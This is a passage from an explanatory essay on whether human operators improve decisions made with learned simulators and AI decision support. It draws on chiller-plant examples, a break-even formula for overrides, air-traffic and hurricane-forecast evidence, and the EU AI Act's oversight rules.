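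So operators can use option sets without much trouble, but the trial doesn't show that option sets improve reliance. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, write that GridOptions mitigates over-reliance and under-reliance, but the trial didn't compare it with a single recommendation. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also included no case in which the program's advice was poor. The flight-planning study gives some reason to doubt that option sets help in such cases. Most of the pilots who saw the computer's bad route at the start also looked at alternatives, but some still chose it because they judged the alternatives by a stricter standard. A table that lists the same kinds of predicted consequences for every option might prevent this, and researchers could test it with cases in which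 the computer recommends a bad option.

Another approach is to help people earlier, while they are still gathering information. *Beyond Recommendations* compared this continuous support with finished recommendations in a study of 32 professional pilots. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond what the system covered, but it worked less well when something disrupted it. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations.

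### Letting people change the advice

People who reject a program after seeing it make mistakes may accept it if they have some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast students' scores on a maths test and could use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, participants were nearly as willing to use the model when the permitted changes were much smaller. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

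The experiment is good evidence of a remedy for disuse, but the remedy offers little protection against bad advice. An operator who may move a setpoint by only 0.5°F can't correct one that is 3°F wrong, and needs a way to reject it. The settings in a chiller recommendation also work together, unlike forecasts for separate students, so an operator who changes only one may make the result worse.

Operators could avoid this problem by changing what the program searches for and letting it search again. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose this for GridOptions after two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked. For example, the operator might fix the layout of one substation and ask the program to find the best layout for a second. How much the operator can do this depends on the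 time available. When a line has just failed, the operator would set a few limits and ask for one plan within minutes. A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, the operator could ask for plans under two forecasts and test each plan against the other forecast. The design also needs a way to manage the results of repeated searches. Koster and colleagues have not yet measured whether the design improves decisions.

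### Showing the plan, the reasoning and the projected outcome

Researchers who design military robots have studied a combination of these remedies. In their scheme, the first level of transparency shows the system's plan, the second adds the reasoning behind it, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. The idea is that people need all three to keep track of a situation when a machine does part of the work.

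In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of the eight, the first choice was wrong because the program lacked some information, such as what the commander intended. As transparency increased, participants made better decisions and trusted the program more, while their workload and response times did not increase.

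The set-up resembles a plant in an important way, because the person had information that the program lacked. But the program was wrong more than a third of the time, more often than one in a plant would be, which gives people a good reason to read every explanation carefully. The participants were also playing a role rather than doing their own job, and the program was not a learned simulator.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, studied people who guided a convoy with help from a route planner that was right 66% of the time. Showing some of the planner's reasoning improved performance and reduced automation bias, but showing more of it reversed part of the benefit. The two experiments displayed different information, so they don't contradict each other, but the second is a reason not to put everything the simulator can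 report on one screen.

### Trials with rail and air-traffic staff

GridOptions is one of the tools studied in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI assistance for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary published by CORDIS, the EU's research-results service, says that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring workload and trust. The summary gives no results from operators. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the project's grid assistant, AINETUS, is now open source, so other grid companies can run their own tests.

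Zieger and Richta (2025), of the German rail infrastructure manager DB InfraGO, describe a pilot of a program that recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains, a task for which dispatchers have until now relied on experience. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that the company is rolling out an AI assistance tool and wants a fully digital decision process for busy routes by 2027. Neither account covers how often dispatchers follow good and bad recommendations.

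Air traffic control has better experiments. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes field studies that MAHALO, a European project, held with 35 working controllers in two countries. The researchers recorded how controllers kept aircraft apart and trained a machine-learning system on those records. They then varied how closely its advice matched the controllers' own style and how much the display explained. The match with their style affected how controllers responded, but advice that copies a person's habits may be easier to accept without being any better. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less keen to act on its advice without inspecting it first.

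*Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (2026) describes a more recent trial of a tool whose advice is closer to a simulator's. The tool, ASTRA, forecasts up to an hour ahead where traffic will become hard to manage and proposes changes of height, speed or direction. Controllers, supervisors and traffic-flow staff used it in real-time simulations, and the researchers assessed its feasibility and its effects on people, capacity and efficiency. These measures are useful, but they do not cover whether people reject wrong forecasts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) have instructors mark AI agents on an exam for trainee controllers, which tests the AI's skill rather than how people use its advice.

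Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) reviewed the literature in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* and found that the field lacks coherent ways to validate its designs with users. The most valuable next trial would simply give working operators some deliberately bad recommendations and compare two screen designs.

### A screen for the chiller plant

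An operator can't study every decision the chiller program makes, so suppose it may adjust setpoints by itself but needs the operator's approval to start or stop a chiller. Suppose also that the thermometer has drifted, as in the earlier example, so the program estimates a load of 600 tons instead of 500 and recommends starting a second chiller.

| When | What the operator sees | Evidence for it | How well the evidence fits |
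|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A bar for the heat that should be leaving (2,410 kW) beside one for the heat measured at the towers (2,060 kW) | People who had such balances diagnosed faults better in a simulated plant | A similar task, but only six people |
| Before | "How many chillers would you run now, and why?" | Forcing steps cut the following of wrong advice from 64% to 48% | Analogy, from photographs of meals |
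| With | One chiller and two chillers side by side, with the same predictions for each | Grid operators found option sets easy to use | Analogy, and no measurement of reliance |
| With | A tested error range, or the words "accuracy unknown" | Pilots used an icing aid better when they saw its current confidence | Analogy, though the aid was a neural network |
| With | "One chiller: water reaches 46.5°F, limit 45°F. Below 550 tons, one chiller is enough." | Reasons and projected outcomes helped people direct unmanned vehicles | Analogy; nobody has tested reversal conditions |
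| With | Buttons to refuse, or to fix a setting and search again | People used a model more when they could adjust its forecasts | Analogy; searching again is an untested proposal |
| After | Predicted and measured power and water temperature, 15 minutes later | Players learned an AI's pattern of mistakes when they saw every result | Analogy, from a sorting game |

The elements are most useful together. The unequal bars indicate that a measurement is probably wrong, and the reversal condition shows how small an error would change the advice. At a flow of 1,200 gallons a minute, each degree on the return thermometer adds 50 tons to the estimated load, so an error of 1°F is enough to raise the estimate from 550 tons to 600. An operator who sees both elements has a good reason to check that thermometer before starting a large machine.

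The question about how many chillers to run comes after the bars because people need the right information before they commit to an answer. It should take a few seconds to answer, and the operator should be able to skip it in an emergency. The screen leaves out the feature attributions and the other candidates' scores, which an engineer can open on a separate page.

If the operator refuses and keeps one chiller running, the result tests the simulator's prediction in the last row of the table. The simulator predicted that the water would reach 46.5°F, but the water peaks at 44.4°F. The operator should still be ready to start the second chiller if the temperature approaches 45°F. If the operator accepts, nobody learns what would have happened with one chiller. The water stays cold, and apart from the unequal bars, the only sign of the faulty thermometer is a power reading somewhat below the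 prediction, which few people would think to investigate.

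## Does the power to override make decisions better?

Managers and lawmakers often treat a person's power to override a program as a safeguard in itself. For a learned simulator, the case for this view rests on four premises:

1. The person can notice when a recommendation is bad.
2. The person knows something that the simulator doesn't.
3. The person has the time and the authority to act.
4. The person's overrides do more good than harm.

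An operator who spots faults, knows the plant and has plenty of time can still make results worse by rejecting good recommendations along with bad ones, so the last premise has to be checked with a calculation.

### Noticing, knowing and having time

A bad recommendation can be hard to notice because the search picked it for its good predicted result, and automation bias makes people less likely to look for contrary evidence. Experts may also not know why the simulator recommends something. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) quotes Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, saying that forecasters don't know why a learned weather model gets a forecast right or wrong. But people can notice a fault without knowing its cause. A forecaster can see that one model disagrees with five others, and an operator can see that a heat balance doesn't add up. This works only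 for faults that leave a visible sign in time, so an operator could easily miss a setpoint that wastes 20 kW.

The usual objection to the premise about knowledge is that engineers could give the simulator whatever the person knows. The European Centre's learned weather model shows how this can happen. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that in 2025 the model predicted hurricanes' paths better than the official US forecasts did but had basically no skill at predicting their strength. A forecaster who knew this could use its paths and ignore its wind speeds. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only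 to the model's single forecasts, not to the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer. If it works for those too, forecasters will no longer need to know about this flaw.

The program's data keeps developing new gaps, though, such as when a pump is dismantled and no sensor records it. People's lasting advantage is therefore knowing recent and unusual facts, more than having general experience. An operator who can enter such facts into the program may not need to override it.

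Whether people have enough time to supervise depends on the process. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, cite automatic fuel-injector pumps, which act too quickly for anyone to supervise each action. They also describe systems in which a person approves decisions but which aren't built to respect that person's judgement. Hurricane forecasters have both time and authority. They issue the official forecast every six hours, about three hours after the observations it starts from.

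### The break-even condition

Let p be the share of recommendations that are faulty, d the share of faulty ones that the operator catches, and w the share of good ones that the operator wrongly overrides. F is the cost of following a faulty recommendation, and G is the cost of overriding a good one. If a correct override costs nothing, the power to override helps when

p·d·F > (1 − p)·w·G.

Suppose the operator catches 60% of the faults and wrongly overrides 5% of the good recommendations, and that a fault causes a loss of 10 units and a wrong override a loss of 1. The table shows what happens over 1,000 recommendations.

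| Faulty share | Faults caught | Cost avoided | Good advice overridden | Cost added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 180 | 48.5 | 48.5 | Saves 131.5 |
| 0.3% | 1.8 | 18 | 49.9 | 49.9 | Loses 31.9 |

The same operator's overrides help in one plant and do harm in the other. They break even when about 0.83% of recommendations, or one in 121, are faulty.

An operator who can't tell good advice from bad overrides both at the same rate, so d equals w and they cancel out of the condition. Overriding then helps only if p·F is greater than (1 − p)·G, which here means that more than 9% of the recommendations are faulty. Above 9%, switching the program off would help the plant even more.

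The assumption that a correct override costs nothing is optimistic. If the operator replaces a bad setting with one that costs 8 units, the override saves only 2 units instead of 10. At a faulty share of 3%, the cost avoided then drops from 180 to 36 units, and overriding increases the total cost. Checking also takes time. The saving of 131.5 units is about 0.13 units per recommendation. If a unit is 10 kilowatt-hours and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that saving is worth about 20 cents, enough to pay an operator for about 18 seconds at $40 an hour.

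### Why a better simulator needs a better overseer

Rearranging the condition shows how well the operator must tell good advice from bad:

d/w > (1 − p)·G / (p·F).

With the costs above, overriding reduces the total cost only if d is at least 3.2 times w when 3% of recommendations are faulty, and 33 times w when 0.3% are. In the example, the operator's d is 12 times w, which is enough at 3% but not at 0.3%. Even if the operator caught every fault at 0.3%, this would avoid a cost of only 30 units, while wrong overrides would add 49.9. If d stayed the same, the operator could wrongly override no more than 1.8% of good recommendations.

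The operator's task may also get harder as the simulator improves. The faults that remain after years of corrections are likely to be subtle, and an operator who rarely sees a fault gets little practice at recognising one. A wrong override can also do more harm, because better advice has a bigger advantage over whatever the operator would do instead. Even so, with this operator overriding, the plant loses less with the better simulator: 61.9 units per 1,000 recommendations when 0.3% are faulty, compared with 168.5 when 3% are. But at 0.3% it would lose only 30 if nobody overrode anything.

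This conclusion reverses when F, the cost of a fault, is very large. When 0.3% of recommendations are faulty, overriding helps once a fault costs about 28 times as much as a wrong override. If a fault wrecks a compressor and costs 1,000 units, the operator needs to catch only one fault in 60 to offset all the wrong overrides. But the rarer faults are, the more each must cost for overriding to help. If only one recommendation in a million is faulty, even an operator who catches every fault does net harm unless a fault costs more than about 50,000 units.

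Whether operators should be able to override the simulator therefore depends on the type of decision. Decisions to start or stop a chiller may have a large F and justify a review each time, while small setpoint changes recommended by the same program may not.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, so the results are directly relevant to the power to override.

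They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
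| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was better alone.

One set of experiments in the review used the same screen design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People must therefore have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are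 also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to the combined result, so a better interface may not make up for a weak overseer. However, the experiments varied widely, and some designs may work despite the averages.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to a plant. Many participants were students or online workers, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores is also slightly biased against it, because the better score tends to be an overestimate (the optimiser's curse), but this bias can't explain a gap as large as −0.54. If AI has improved faster than people since 2023, more tasks now belong in the group where adding a person lowered performance.

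### Hurricane forecasters against the best model

Hurricane forecasting provides newer evidence from experts doing their own jobs. The US National Hurricane Center began using learned weather models in its operations in 2025. Its forecasters consult many learned and physics-based models, then decide on a single official forecast of the storm's track (path) and intensity (wind speed). They can depart from any model, although they aren't accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

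The Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares its official 2025 forecasts with those of the models. The table shows the average track error, in nautical miles, for the official forecasts and for Google DeepMind's learned model.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
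| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15 to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead, which the report describes as "slightly" better. In the eastern Pacific, they were 27% smaller at four days. On intensity, the forecasters were within 1.5 knots of the model at every lead time in the Atlantic and beat it at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

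In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. The official track forecasts did surpass those of the older models, the best of which had about 5% less skill over 2023 to 2025, but they did not surpass the learned model's in 2025.

One season is a small sample, and the five-day comparison uses only 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 from the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms. Forecasters also had to decide how far to trust a new model before it had a record, which is harder than naming the best model after the season. But the model did well again in 2026. Local 10 reports figures compiled up to 6 September by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, in which the model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days but only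 matched the official forecasts on intensity. These figures are unofficial and combine the Atlantic and the Pacific. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic was quiet and the Pacific busy, so the result probably depends heavily on Pacific storms, where the model also had its largest lead in 2025. The Center published its 2025 figures in March 2026 and has not yet published any for 2026.

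A little arithmetic shows how sensible experts can lose to a model they are free to use. Suppose two models have errors that average zero, with typical sizes σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₁ is the smaller, and that the errors have correlation ρ. A weighted average of the two can beat the better model only if

ρ < σ₁/σ₂.

If two models have typical errors of 90 and 100 miles and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, giving the better model three-quarters of the weight reduces the error to 89 miles. If the better model improves to 60 miles at the same correlation, giving the other any weight increases the error, and an equal blend has an error of 76 miles. Blending worked well when the leading models were about equally accurate, but it adds error when one becomes much more accurate than the others. Hogsett argues that learned and physics-based models make different kinds of errors. If so, the correlation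 is low and a blend may still help, but the weights have to be updated as the models change. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its automatic blends in 2026.

A forecast's steadiness matters as well as its average error. A forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use for an evacuation, so forecasters move theirs gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around at first. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An unnecessary evacuation is a cost in the break-even condition that track error doesn't measure. Steadiness may not require a person, since a program could also limit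 how far a forecast moves at each update. None of these sources compares such a program with the forecasters.

The forecasters' record is better for sudden strengthening, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models in the comparison did. Such episodes are rare and very dangerous, so F is large. Most of that period came before the Center began using the learned model, so it is unclear whether forecasters keep this advantage.

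### Oversight as a legal duty

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that relying on it anyway makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

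He proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve this before the algorithm was used.

Green's examples concern decisions about people, such as risk scores in criminal courts, where nobody may ever learn what the right decision was. Lumbroso describes a Virginia study in which judges departed from identical risk scores differently depending on race. The judges didn't have to record reasons that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases together. Engineers usually have measurements to judge by, so a plant can estimate p, d and w before it relies on its operators. This makes Green's demand for evidence easier to meet in engineering, so there is less excuse for ignoring it. The Virginia study also suggests analysing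 overrides in bulk, for example by shift or by weather, because a bad habit may not show in any single case.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their suppliers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

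- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

As adopted, the Act treats AI used in engineering as high-risk in two main cases. The first is AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The second is AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. A learned simulator that helps keep the pressure in a gas network safe could therefore be high-risk. A program that only saves energy in an office building's chiller plant probably isn't, and neither is a surrogate that shortlists car shapes.

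These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Manheim and Homewood object that the Act presents oversight as effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires, which leaves standards bodies to work out what counts. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether they realistically can. Telling operators about automation bias, for example, doesn't reliably prevent it.

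Article 14 of the Act requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every output. A plant could comply with well-chosen limits, alarms and a stop button. For a program that makes 288 decisions a day, these would probably protect people better than having a person approve each decision. But a supplier could also provide all the right controls to an operator who has no realistic chance of knowing when to use them.

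### Setting bounds in place of reviewing cases

The main alternative to case-by-case review is for people to set limits in advance on what the program may do and have automatic checks enforce them. Google's data-centre operators switched to this kind of approach when their program took direct control.

The break-even condition also applies to an automatic check. Suppose a check catches only 40% of faulty recommendations but wrongly blocks just 0.5% of good ones, and that control passes to the old rules whenever it blocks a recommendation. With a faulty share of 0.3% and the same costs as before, the check avoids 12 units of cost per 1,000 recommendations and adds 5, for a net saving of about 7. The operator caught more faults but lost 31.9 units overall. A check also doesn't get tired, and engineers can measure its d and w on thousands of past decisions before they install it.

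Checks and people can do better together. The check in this example blocks about six recommendations in every 1,000, and about 19% of those are faulty, far above the 0.83% at which an operator's overrides break even. If the check passes them to an operator instead of the old rules, and the operator still catches 60% of faults and wrongly overrides 5% of sound recommendations, the saving is 7 units, about the same as when the check acts alone. But an operator with six cases to study instead of 1,000 has much more time for each. If that raises the share of faults caught to 90%, the saving rises to about 10.5 units.

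Bounds handle unforeseen situations less well than people do. Manheim and Homewood point out that preset bounds are sufficient without human oversight only if designers have formalised every relevant system and situation. Designers do this routinely for a fuel injector, but it was very hard for the chiller plant. Even a complete set of bounds can become wrong when conditions change.

Operators therefore still need to be able to tighten a bound when they learn something new, and to stop the process when they see danger. Both actions are more likely than routine review to meet the break-even condition. An operator who tightens a bound adds a fact the simulator lacks, without having to judge each recommendation. An emergency stop is for faults with a very large F, where even an operator who misses most of them is worth having. Reviewing the bounds requires time away from the controls and records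 of what the checks blocked and let through. People can do this work at their own pace.
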